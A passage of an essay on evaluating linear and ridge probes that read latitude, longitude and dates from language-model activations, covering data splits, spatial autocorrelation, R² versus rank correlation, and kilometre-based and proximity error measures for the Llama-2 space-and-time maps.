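# Evaluating regression probes for places and dates: metrics, data splits and autocorrelation

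## Probes that predict places and dates, and why neighbours matter

A regression probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict a number, such as the latitude of a city whose name the network has just processed or the year a song came out. If the probe predicts well for names that were not used to fit it, the network's internal state carries information about places or dates. Whether researchers can conclude that it also contains something like a map depends on how they measure the error and which names they hold out for testing. Both choices are harder here than for most other targets, because places and dates have neighbours whose answers are almost the same.

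The best-known maps of this kind come from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They fitted probes to Llama-2, a family of large language models that Meta released in 2023, and recovered a recognisable outline of the continents. Later critics have reused the paper's data and its split of names into training and test sets.

### Activations and the ridge formula

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. This vector has 4,096 entries in the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 in the largest, which has 70 billion. A single entry may not correspond to anything a person could name.

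A linear probe multiplies every entry by a weight and adds up the results. For a date it needs one set of weights, and for a place it needs two, one for latitude and one for longitude. Suppose there are n names. Stack their activations as the rows of a matrix A, put the true answers in a matrix Y, and write W for the weights. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which picks the weights by

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y .$$

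The first term is the squared error on the names used for fitting. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying a new name's activation by Ŵ gives the predicted answer.

With a single activation entry, a, and a single target, y, the formula reduces to w = Σay / (Σa² + λ), so the penalty shrinks the weight. If Σay is 20 and Σa² is 10, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 when λ is 10. The penalised weight fits the training names worse, but the penalty makes the probe steadier. This is because many entries of an activation rise and fall together, and an unpenalised fit can put a large positive weight on one entry and a large negative weight on its near-duplicate to fit small irregularities in the training names. If the targets are centred on their mean, a very large λ pushes every prediction towards that mean.

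Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training set. For each candidate λ, they predicted the place or date of each training name from a probe fitted to all the others, then kept the λ with the smallest error.

### Six lists of names

Their data consist of three lists of places and three lists of people, works and events.

| Dataset | Names | What the probe predicts | Example |
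|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | Caspian Sea |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | Stephen King's It |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | A *New York Times* headline on the hajj |

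The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include cities, lakes and buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, because a language model may never have learned about very obscure places. The New York list instead comes from the city government's register of schools, churches, bridges and housing projects, and most of its entries are obscure. For the historical figures, they kept at most the 350 most famous people who died in each decade.

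Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the base Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and saved the activation on the name's last token at every layer. These models process text from left to right, so only the activation on the last token can draw on the whole name. But about a quarter of the world places ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", where a probe on the last token would have read the activation on "Iowa". They therefore reworded such names, in this case to "Iowa's Dallas County". The probed token is then no longer part of the state's name, but the network's attention mechanism can still carry information forward from the state's name earlier in the string.

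### Why the score comes from names outside the fit

A probe on the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate. The New York list has 19,838 names, fewer than two and a half per weight. With so few names per weight, a probe can match its training names closely by fitting their quirks, and Gurnee and Tegmark say that their probes can engage in "substantial memorization". This is overfitting, which Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, describe as a fit to artefacts of one dataset that do not carry over to new data. The remedy is to score the model on data that was not used to train it.

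Hornung and colleagues hold that test data should resemble the new cases to which the model will be applied. For a commercial forecast, those cases depend on what the customer will use it for. Nobody needs a probe on Llama-2 to look up where a place is, so the new cases have to come from the claim that the score is meant to support. The claim that a probe can predict a place's coordinates from an activation, given many labelled places around it, is weaker than the claim that it can do so anywhere on the globe.

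Gurnee and Tegmark released a fixed split of names into training and test sets. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reused it for world places and historical figures, and his test set of 7,316 figures implies that roughly a fifth of the names are held out. The split is not purely random for two of the lists, because all New York locations in the same complex, such as one university's buildings, fall on the same side, as do all works by the same creator. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked the released files for all six lists (186,669 rows) and confirmed this grouping. He also refitted one of the New York probes and came within 0.001 of the published score, so the set-up is reproducible.

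### Autocorrelation and Moran's I

Autocorrelation is the tendency of values close together in space or time to be more alike than values far apart. Ecologists have worried about it for longer than people who fit probes have. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of an antelope population whose size is similar from one year to the next, and of lizards that spread from island to island, so that nearby islands have similar populations. The paper treats membership of a common group, such as a herd, as a related source of dependence. The probing data contain all three kinds of dependence, since places have spatial neighbours, deaths and headlines have neighbours in time, and songs by one artist form a group.

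The usual summary of spatial autocorrelation is Moran's I. For N places with values x₁ to x_N and mean x̄,

$$I = \frac{N}{S} \times \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, d_i\, d_j}{\sum_i d_i^2},$$

where d_i is the deviation of x_i from the mean, w_ij is a weight that equals 1 if place j counts as a neighbour of place i and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of all the weights. A pair of neighbours adds to the total when both values lie on the same side of the mean, and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides.

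In a simple example, six towns lie along a road that runs due north, at latitudes 41, 42, 43, 44, 45 and 46 degrees, and only adjacent towns count as neighbours. The mean latitude is 43.5, so the deviations run from −2.5 to +2.5 and their squares sum to 17.5. The five products of adjacent deviations are 3.75, 0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75, which sum to 8.75. The sum over i and j counts each pair in both directions, so it equals 17.5 and S equals 10. Therefore I = (6/10) × (17.5/17.5) = 0.6. With a hundred evenly spaced towns, the same calculation gives 0.98.

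If the same six numbers are in a jumbled order across the towns, such as 42, 45, 46, 41, 43, 44, as they might be for a quantity unrelated to position, Moran's I drops to −0.26. This is close to −0.2, the average expected by chance for six places. If high and low values alternate along the road (41, 46, 42, 45, 43, 44), Moran's I is −0.91.

The value of I depends on what counts as a neighbour, and papers define this differently. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) uses a fixed number of nearest points. *TopoLM* (2024), which studies a language model whose units have positions in a plane, counts any unit that shares an edge or a corner. A value of I is therefore hard to interpret unless the neighbour rule is reported with it.

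Moran's I summarises a whole map in one number, so it doesn't show how far apart two places can be and still have similar values. A variogram shows this by plotting half the average squared difference between the values at two places against the distance between them. For rainfall or soil, the curve typically climbs and then flattens. The distance at which it flattens is the autocorrelation range, beyond which two values are no more alike than any two picked at random. *Spatial Cross-Validation*, Colling's guide to a software package for spatial data, gives the example of 1,000 observations on a dense grid in a study area 200 km across. If the range is 50 km, they may be equivalent to only about 100 independent observations. That figure is a rough illustration, but a test set full of near-copies of training data does contain less independent evidence than its size suggests.

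### When the target is the position itself

A latitude probe's target is position itself, so two places 10 km apart have nearly the same target value by definition. An ecologist, by contrast, has to measure whether neighbouring islands have similar numbers of lizards. Dates work the same way as latitude, and two people who died in the same year have exactly the same target value. The only exception is longitude, which jumps from +180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, so two neighbouring Fijian islands can have nearly opposite values. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) avoids this jump by fitting probes for the same landmarks to three-dimensional coordinates on a globe.

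Latitude has no autocorrelation range, meaning there is no distance beyond which the values at two places become unrelated. Two places h degrees apart from north to south always differ in latitude by h, so the variogram in that direction is h²/2 and keeps rising to the edge of the map. A researcher therefore cannot use the target's variogram to choose a safe distance between training and test place names.

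The lists are dense enough for this to matter. If the world places were spread evenly over the Earth's land, they would be about 60 km apart, but they cluster. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed, for example, an excess of British railway stations. The headlines average about seven a day over the eleven years. In a decade with the full 350 historical figures, a test figure has about 280 contemporaries in the training set.

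Neighbouring towns have similar coordinates, but a training label for one helps a probe locate the other only if their activations are also similar, because the probe's only input is the activation. There are good reasons to expect similar activations. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2026), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, point out that the Wikipedia articles on Loughborough and Market Harborough, two English towns, both mention "market town" and "Leicester" near the top, and a model trained to predict such words will probably process the two names similarly. Barenholtz makes the same argument for dates, noting that writers describe historical figures in the vocabulary of the figures' era.

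De Sabbata and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, another language model, about 20,000 place names from Britain, Italy and four US states, and computed Moran's I on the network's activity. They rejected the hypothesis that the activity for a place name is unrelated to the activity for the names of nearby places. However, their prompts included the country, province or state, which by itself makes the activity for neighbours similar, so the test does not show how much of the similarity comes from knowledge of the towns.

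A probe can score well above zero even on an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a ridge probe for the coordinates of street intersections in Manhattan, fitted on 80 per cent of them and tested on the rest. It reached an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On a network of the same design with random weights, the probe reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. A random network has learned nothing about Manhattan, so those scores must reflect the inputs and how the network computes features from them.

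A probe's test score therefore depends heavily on which names go into the test set. A random split assigns each name to training or test by chance, regardless of where its neighbours go. A grouped split keeps related names, such as all songs by one artist, on the same side. In a block hold-out, a researcher removes a whole region or period from the training data and tests only on that. Block cross-validation repeats this until every block has served once as test data.

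Gurnee and Tegmark's default train-test split groups New York buildings and artists' works, but they describe no grouping for the other four lists. The New York grouping is also narrow. It keeps two halls of one university together, but can put them in the test set while the church across the street is in the training set. Barenholtz notes that a random split tests generalisation only to new items from familiar groups. Choosing the ridge penalty λ by leave-one-out cross-validation has the same weakness, because the towns around the held-out town stay in the training set. Roberts and colleagues warn that this kind of dependence favours models that are too complex. For a ridge probe, that would mean a penalty too small for predicting places in a region with no training names.

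A random split can inflate a probe's score only slightly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports probes on language models that read long sequences generated by random processes with hidden states. The probes predicted the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. These probabilities change slowly, so consecutive positions have similar answers. The median R² was 0.986 under a random split, 0.970 when the probe was trained on the first fifth of the window and tested on the rest, and 0.976 on entirely separate sequences. For one process, however, the two stricter tests showed the score falling steadily as a parameter of the process increased, while the random split did not.

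## What R² and rank correlation say about the Llama-2 maps

Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes on the test names mainly by out-of-sample R², and sometimes by Spearman correlation. Both scores equal 1 for perfect predictions, but they are sensitive to different kinds of error. One argument for a map inside Llama-2 depends on the difference between the two scores.

### R² compares the probe with a constant guess

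For test names with true values y_i and predictions ŷ_i,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

The numerator is the probe's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error from ignoring the activations and predicting the mean ȳ for every name. R² is therefore the share of this baseline error that the probe removes, and it is 0 when the probe only matches the baseline.

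Definitions differ over whether ȳ is the mean of the training names or of the test names. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) treats R² as a comparison of two predictive models, one of which always predicts ȳ, so ȳ has to come from the training data. In the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the function *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* receives only the true test values and the predictions, so it has to use the test mean. The test mean is the constant with the smallest squared error on the test names, so using it makes the denominator as small as possible and gives an R² no higher than the training mean would.

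On a random split, it makes almost no difference whether R² uses the training mean or the test mean as its baseline. Hawinkel and colleagues show that estimating the mean from n training cases multiplies the expected squared error of predicting that mean by (n+1)/n, an increase of about 0.003% for the world places. The choice matters when all the test names come from one region. R² measured against that region's own mean can then be negative even if the probe puts the region roughly in the right place.

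R² has no lower bound, because predictions can be arbitrarily wrong. In an example from scikit-learn's documentation, the true values are 1, 2, 3 and the predictions are 3, 2, 1. The squared errors of these predictions sum to 8, while always predicting the mean gives 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. An ordinary least-squares fit with an intercept can't have a negative R² on its own training data, because always predicting the mean is one of the possible fits, but it can on new data.

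### Spearman correlation looks only at order

To compute the Spearman correlation, rank the true values, rank the predictions, and take the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties among m names, this simplifies to

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where d_i is the difference between a name's two ranks. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that five towns have true latitudes of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Always guessing the mean, 20, gives a squared error of 1,000. Here are two probes that fail in different ways:

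| Probe | Predictions | Squared error | R² | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | 720 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Swapped | 0, 10, 20, 40, 30 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The compressed probe predicts a latitude of 20 degrees north for a town on the equator, but its Spearman correlation is still perfect because errors of any size leave Spearman unchanged if they preserve the order. R² does reflect the error, but it doesn't show how easy the error is to correct. Multiplying each prediction by 5 and subtracting 100 makes all five exact.

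R² tends to drop very little when a probe puts close neighbours in the wrong order. If the two northernmost towns were at 30 and 31 degrees and the probe swapped them, R² would be 0.997, while Spearman would still be 0.90. Spearman drops by the same amount whether the two swapped towns are one degree apart or ten.

The two kinds of fault can be separated exactly. Let r be the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predictions and true values, s_ŷ and s_y their standard deviations, and b the mean prediction minus the mean true value. With the test mean in the denominator,

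$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_{\hat{y}}}{s_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{b}{s_y}\right)^2 .$$

The second term is the reduction in R² from giving the predictions the wrong spread, and the third is the reduction from shifting them all. For the compressed probe, R² is 1 − 0.64 − 0.08 = 0.28, so nearly all of the loss comes from compression. An ordinary least-squares fit makes both terms zero on its own training data, which is why textbooks treat R² and r² as the same thing.

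Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows that the identity fails for held-out predictions and derives the expected value of each score. For an unpenalised probe that has twice as many training cases as weights and would explain half the variance with unlimited data, her formulas give an expected R² of about 0 and an expected correlation of about 0.5, even if no case has an unusual influence on the fit. Errors in the fitted weights scatter the predictions, which lowers R² more than it lowers the correlation. A probe can therefore reach a respectable correlation on new names while being no more accurate than a constant prediction.

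The New York City list is close to those proportions, with about 1.9 training names per weight in the largest model. Tipton assumes independent cases, but neighbouring buildings are not independent, and the ridge penalty is meant to limit this kind of loss. The calculation still shows that R² depends on the number of training names as well as on the activations. Hawinkel and colleagues include that dependence in their definition of R². An R² of 0.36 describes Llama-2 together with a probe fitted on a certain number of names, and a longer list might well have raised it.

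### The 2023 scores

Gurnee and Tegmark found that R² rose through the first half of each network's layers and then levelled off. The scores below come from a layer 60 per cent of the way through. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with one layer of 256 units. The last column shows the typical error as a fraction of the targets' standard deviation, computed from the 70B linear score.

| Dataset | 7B linear | 7B nonlinear | 70B linear | 70B nonlinear | 70B linear error, in SDs |
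|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.30 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.37 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.80 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.41 |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.34 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.50 |

Because nonlinear probes hardly improved on linear ones, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* concluded that Llama-2 represents space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can read them out. I think the table supports the weaker claim. On world places, the nonlinear probe had a higher R² at all three model sizes, and when R² is already close to 1, a small increase can remove a much larger share of the remaining squared error. Going from 0.911 to 0.926 removes 17 per cent of it.

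Where the nonlinear probe scored lower than the linear one, the result is only weak evidence against nonlinear structure in the activations. A network with 256 such units can compute any linear function of the activations, so its lower score on the 7B headlines (0.467, against 0.564 for the linear probe) must come from how it was fitted. It had over a million weights and about 22,700 training headlines, so it probably overfitted, and a probe that overfits this badly could miss nonlinear structure.

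The table has no error bars, which Hawinkel and colleagues say is the norm for out-of-sample R². Garg provides some idea of their size for New York. He scored a predictor based on the spelling of the names on the same test set, resampling whole building complexes, and got 0.33 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The gap between the 70B linear and nonlinear probes, 0.047, is about as large as one arm of that interval. (Two probes scored on the same names share much of their sampling error, so a direct comparison would be tighter.)

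R² also makes it hard to judge how much a bigger model helps. Gurnee and Tegmark say that the largest model has the best relative performance on New York, and suggest that large enough models could form detailed maps of single cities. Going from 7B to 70B multiplies the New York R² by 1.6, more than for any other list, but the same percentage cut in squared error gives a larger ratio when the starting R² is lower. Measured by the share of squared error removed, New York improved least of the six lists, by 18 per cent, against 25 per cent for world places and 46 per cent for entertainment.

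### From R² to degrees, kilometres and years

A probe's root-mean-square error equals the standard deviation of the targets multiplied by the square root of 1 − R². The best linear world probe has an R² of 0.911, so its error is about 0.30 standard deviations. A few very large errors can raise this figure well above the error for most places.

Converting R² into a typical error in degrees or years requires the standard deviation of the targets. Gurnee and Tegmark plot the distribution of their targets but don't report its standard deviation, though anyone could compute it from the coordinates they released. If, for example, the world places had a standard deviation of 25 degrees in latitude and the R² of 0.911 held for latitude alone, the typical error would be about 7.5 degrees, or 830 km. If the headlines were spread evenly over the eleven years, their standard deviation would be 3.2 years,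 and the typical error would be 1.6 years for the 70B model and 2.1 years for the 7B model.

A predictor can earn a high R² from only coarse information about the target. Suppose an evenly spread target is divided into k equal bands, and the predictor assigns each name the midpoint of its band. Its R² is 1 − 1/k², which gives 0.75 for two bands, 0.89 for three and 0.94 for four. The 70B headline score of 0.746 is therefore about what a predictor would get from only whether a headline appeared before or after the middle of 2015, and the world score of 0.911 falls between the scores for three and four bands. The real targets are not perfectly evenly spread, and the probes' errors may not follow this pattern.

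The same arithmetic explains why the scores for the world and for New York City cannot be compared directly. R² measures squared error relative to the variance of the targets in the same dataset, and places across the world are spread far more widely than places in New York. Suppose the New York places have a north-south standard deviation of 10 km. An R² of 0.359 then means a typical error of 8 km, about a hundredth of the illustrative world error of 830 km. A probe that always predicted the city's average latitude would score 0, although its typical error would be only 10 km. With an error of 830 km, the New York probe would have an R² of around −6,900.

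Placing a building within a city is a different task from placing a city on the globe, and most of the New York names are obscure, as Gurnee and Tegmark note, so these results don't mean that Llama-2 knows New York better than it knows the world. Garg argues more generally that a probe's R² has no fixed meaning across datasets, because it also depends on how well simple features of the input already predict the target. Even within one dataset, an error of 500 km matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia, so Gurnee and Tegmark added a third measure, proximity error.

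### What the average of latitude and longitude hides

A place has two coordinates, and each gets its own R². Gurnee and Tegmark averaged the two scores, so their average of 0.911 could mean that both coordinates score 0.911, or that one scores 0.962 and the other 0.860. In the uneven case, the typical errors are 0.19 and 0.37 standard deviations.

Longitudes range over twice as many degrees as latitudes, so it matters which coordinate the probe predicts worse. By default, scikit-learn's R² function weights the two coordinates equally, but it can also weight each by its variance. If longitude had three times the standard deviation of latitude, variance weighting would give it nine times the weight. The uneven probe would then score 0.95 if longitude were its better coordinate and 0.87 if it were the worse one, while the equally weighted average would be 0.911 in both cases. Neither average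 measures distance on the ground, because a degree of longitude covers 111 km at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north.

### The experiment with few principal components

Gurnee and Tegmark repeated their fits with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights to limit how much their probes could memorise. They fitted these smaller probes to only the k largest principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.

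As they increased k, the Spearman correlation on the test names rose much faster than R². They took this gap as further evidence that the model represents space and time explicitly. They thought the top dozen or so components already contain the order of places and dates, and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert the model's coordinate system into degrees or years.

Some of that gap would appear regardless of what the activations contained. For a probe whose predictions have the right spread and no overall shift, R² is close to the square of the correlation, which is smaller than the correlation itself when the correlation is between 0 and 1. If predictions and targets follow a joint normal distribution, the Spearman correlation is (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which is only slightly below r. An R² of 0.10 then corresponds to a Spearman of 0.30, an R² of 0.25 to 0.48, and an R² of 0.50 to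 0.69. Components that held only a noisy copy of latitude, with no foreign coordinate system to convert, would produce the same pattern. Testing their claim requires comparing Spearman with the square root of R², which they don't do.

(The same trap awaits anyone who compares single neurons with probes. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the 7B model whose activity has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. That looks level with the full probe's R² of 0.788. Squared, it is about 0.59.)

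Converting between coordinate systems also doesn't explain why a probe would need hundreds of components before R² catches up. If the model's coordinates were just latitude and longitude shifted, rotated and stretched, a linear probe could undo that with two weights and a constant for each output. The compressed probe's error is of this simple kind, and a correction fitted to the training names would remove most of it.

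One possible explanation is that the network's internal scale is nonlinear. Suppose that five events happened 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 centuries ago, and that the network spaces them evenly, as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is perfect, but the best straight line through these points has an R² of only 0.87, and a linear probe would need further components to capture the curve. This would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's reading well. The other possible explanation is that the later components hold information about location that the leading ones lack, in which case the extra weights are finding the map rather than converting its scale. One way to distinguish the two would be to fit a single rising curve on the training names, apply it to the predictions from a dozen components, and score them again. If the scale is the problem, R² should rise nearly to the level of the full probe.

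I find the claim that order is present in the leading components more convincing, though that order may be coarse. Directions related to location must account for a good part of the variation among activations, or they would not be among the largest components. But a high rank correlation requires very little detail. For an evenly spread target, knowing only which half of the range each name belongs to gives a Spearman correlation of 0.87. Components that separated names by continent or language could therefore score well with no order inside each group. Gurnee and Tegmark observed that the first several components clustered names by type of entity, so the leading components do at least partly sort names into groups.

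### R² as a yardstick for model size

R² is more reliable for comparing models on the same test names. The denominator is then the same for every model, so a higher R² always means a lower squared error (or, if R² is averaged over two coordinates, as it usually is, a lower average of the two standardised squared errors).

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) used the score this way in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. Like Gurnee and Tegmark, they fitted ridge probes and reported R², using the same world places and splitting strategy. Their models ranged from very small ones to Llama-2 and included encoders such as BERT, which process a whole text at once instead of from left to right. They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and probed its last token.

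R² rose consistently with model size within each family, and even tiny models gave a recognisable map. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times larger. Gurnee and Tegmark had also seen a wide gap between Llama-2 and Pythia, which they suspected came from the amount of training text. Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

Larger models also have longer activations, which give the probe more weights to fit. To check whether this alone explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself. The scores fell slightly, and they concluded that dimension was not the cause. The check is weaker than it seems, because duplicating every entry in ridge regression has exactly the same effect as halving the penalty λ, since the probe can split each weight between the two copies. Duplication adds no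 new directions, whereas a larger model does. Reducing every model's activations to the same number of principal components would have been a better control.

The train-test split was random, so at every model size most test places had near neighbours in the training set. A larger model could therefore have a higher R² because it forms a better map, or because it gives more similar activations to places that belong together. Comparing R² across model sizes cannot separate these two explanations.

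They also compared continents, using mean squared error instead of the overall score. This was sensible because a separate R² for each continent would have divided the error by a different spread. In the Pythia family, error fell on every continent as the models grew, but the gaps between continents did not shrink significantly. Pythia-1B did poorly in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Error tended to be lower in countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text, though the relationship was mild, and a place's population made no difference.

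Godey and colleagues also computed the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, on the errors. It rose with model size, and they describe the larger models as more geographically biased. However, halving every error would leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. Its rise means that errors shrank by a larger proportion in some places than in others, and the larger model could still be more accurate on every continent.

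## Errors in kilometres and proximity error

Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between the US East Coast and Siberia depends on which other cities lie within 500 km. A probe that misplaces New York by 500 km may put it beyond Boston or Washington, while the same error in Siberia may not pass another city. R² and Spearman correlation cannot show this difference, and neither gives an error in kilometres.

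### Distance on a sphere

The shortest route between two points over the Earth's surface follows a great circle, which is a circle whose centre is the centre of the Earth. For points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, the length of that route is

$$d = 2R \arcsin \sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \, \sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}},$$

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. This is the haversine formula. Its two cosines shrink the effect of a longitude difference towards the poles, where the meridians converge. A longitude error of 30 degrees is 3,336 km at the equator and 573 km at 80 degrees north, but it adds the same amount to a squared error in degrees.

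The 180° meridian causes larger distortions. If a place at Fiji's latitude lies at 179° east and the probe predicts 179° west, the prediction is off by 213 km. Subtracting the longitudes gives an error of 358 degrees, which adds as much to the total squared error as about 1,280 errors of 10 degrees.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, objected to squared error on both grounds. They fitted linear probes to two language models with under 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, minimising either squared error in degrees or great-circle distance. Chinese and Japanese cities intermingled on the squared-error probe's map, while the distance-trained probe separated the two countries and put their cities roughly in the right territory. However, this comparison is only visual, and the names included each city's administrative district, as in "London, Ontario", which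 may have helped both probes to group cities.

Scoring a probe by great-circle distance does not correct errors caused by fitting it in degrees. If a network's activations do not distinguish Fijian islands just west of the 180° meridian from those just east of it, the least-squares prediction for all of them is a longitude near 0°, on the other side of the world.

### A probe with three coordinates

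The three-dimensional probe that jacob_drori described on LessWrong avoids this problem. Its targets are the coordinates

$$(x, y, z) = R\,(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\; \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\; \sin\varphi),$$

so neighbouring islands have similar targets on both sides of the meridian, and nothing special happens at the poles.

jacob_drori trained a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict the positions of places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world list. On a held-out 20 per cent of the names, the predictions were off by an average of 535 miles (861 km). However, jacob_drori had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not identify their countries, so the error on the full list would probably be larger.

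The 535 miles are also measured in a straight line through the Earth. Between two points on the surface that far apart, the route along the surface is less than 1 km longer. But a linear probe's predictions can lie off the surface. If the probe averages several possible locations, its prediction falls inside the globe. A prediction directly beneath the right town but 10 per cent too close to the Earth's centre is 637 km off by this measure, although it would be in the right place on a map. Projecting each prediction radially onto the surface and then applying the haversine formula would give the error on the map.

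### Mean, median and the share within a radius

The usual ways of reducing a list of errors in kilometres to a single score can disagree badly. Suppose a probe misses four towns by 20, 60, 100 and 140 km, and places London, England, at London, Ontario, 5,880 km away. The mean error is 1,240 km, more than eight times the error for any of the four towns, while the median is 100 km. A second probe that misses all five places by 170 km has a much better mean but a worse median.

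Researchers who match place names in text to coordinates often report the share of predictions within 161 km (100 miles). *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) defines this score alongside the mean error. The first probe above scores 80 per cent and the second scores 0, because all its errors are just over 161 km. The paper also uses a score based on the logarithm of the error, so an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 km worsens the score about as much as an increase from 100 to 200 km. This limits the influence of a few huge errors without a cut-off.

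The radius has to suit the task. A probe that always predicted the centre of New York City would score 100 per cent on the New York list with a radius of 161 km. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) instead sorts errors into bands of under 1 km, 1 to 10 km and over 10 km, and reports the mean and median with bootstrap confidence intervals. The intervals are important because only 43 test documents had verified coordinates.

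All of these scores treat a place as a point. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* gives the example of a system that links a mention of Sydney to Australia, which is geographically correct but fails any test based on the distance between their centres. Gurnee and Tegmark's world list has the same problem with large features. The Caspian Sea is about 1,000 km long, so a prediction can fall within the sea and still be hundreds of kilometres from the listed coordinates.

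Squared error and distance error also favour different predictions when a name is ambiguous. If the activation for "London" makes England and Ontario equally likely, a probe fitted by squared error predicts a point in the Atlantic, roughly 3,000 km from both. If England is 70% likely and Ontario 30%, the squared-error prediction moves only part of the way to England, while the prediction with the smallest expected distance is the English London itself. A probe fitted to minimise distance, like that of Chen and colleagues, should therefore favour one of the two locations, where an ordinary ridge probe would predict a point between them.

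### Kilometres compared with a shuffled control

Kilometre errors on their own don't show how much a probe has learned, because the error of an uninformed guess depends on how far apart the places are. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, dealt with this two years before the Llama-2 maps. They took 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, fitted probes on a random 80 per cent and measured the average distance error on the rest. They then shuffled the coordinates among the cities, refitted the probe, and repeated this ten times to get an average control error. Their score was

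$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{control error}},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 when the real coordinates are no easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

With linear probes, the scores for cities were 0.555 for the large version of BERT, 0.498 for Word2Vec and 0.364 for GPT-2. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, had the best score (0.666) when the probe was a small neural network. Average errors across the models and probes were about 2,500 to 5,000 km. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the predictions were fairly accurate by continent but not precise, and that language models encoded only limited geographic information.

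Gurnee and Tegmark attribute that conclusion to the small size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. But part of the contrast with their own maps comes from the choice of score. An R² of 0.911 means that the root-mean-square error is 70 per cent smaller than that of a constant guess. The comparable 2021 figures are 56 per cent for the large BERT and 67 per cent for Word2Vec with the neural-network probe, so the gap is much narrower than the word "limited" implies. The comparison is rough because the lists of places differ and only one of the scores squares the errors. A probe fitted to shuffled coordinates can also do worse than a constant guess, which would inflate the 2021 scores.

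### Counting the predictions that come nearer

Error reduction takes account of how widely a whole list is spread, but a miss on the East Coast still counts the same as one in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark designed proximity error to adjust for local differences. For a place i with true position p_i and predicted position p̂_i, take a pool of m other entities and count those whose predictions lie closer to p_i than p̂_i does:

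$$\text{PE}_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[\, d(\hat{p}_j, p_i) < d(\hat{p}_i, p_i) \,\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For dates, d is the difference in time.

Suppose the pool contains 400 other entities and the probe misses an East Coast city by 500 km. If the probe places 60 of the others closer to the city's true position than it places the city itself, the proximity error is 60/400 = 0.15. If it also misses a Siberian town by 500 km but places only 2 others closer, the town's proximity error is 2/400 = 0.005.

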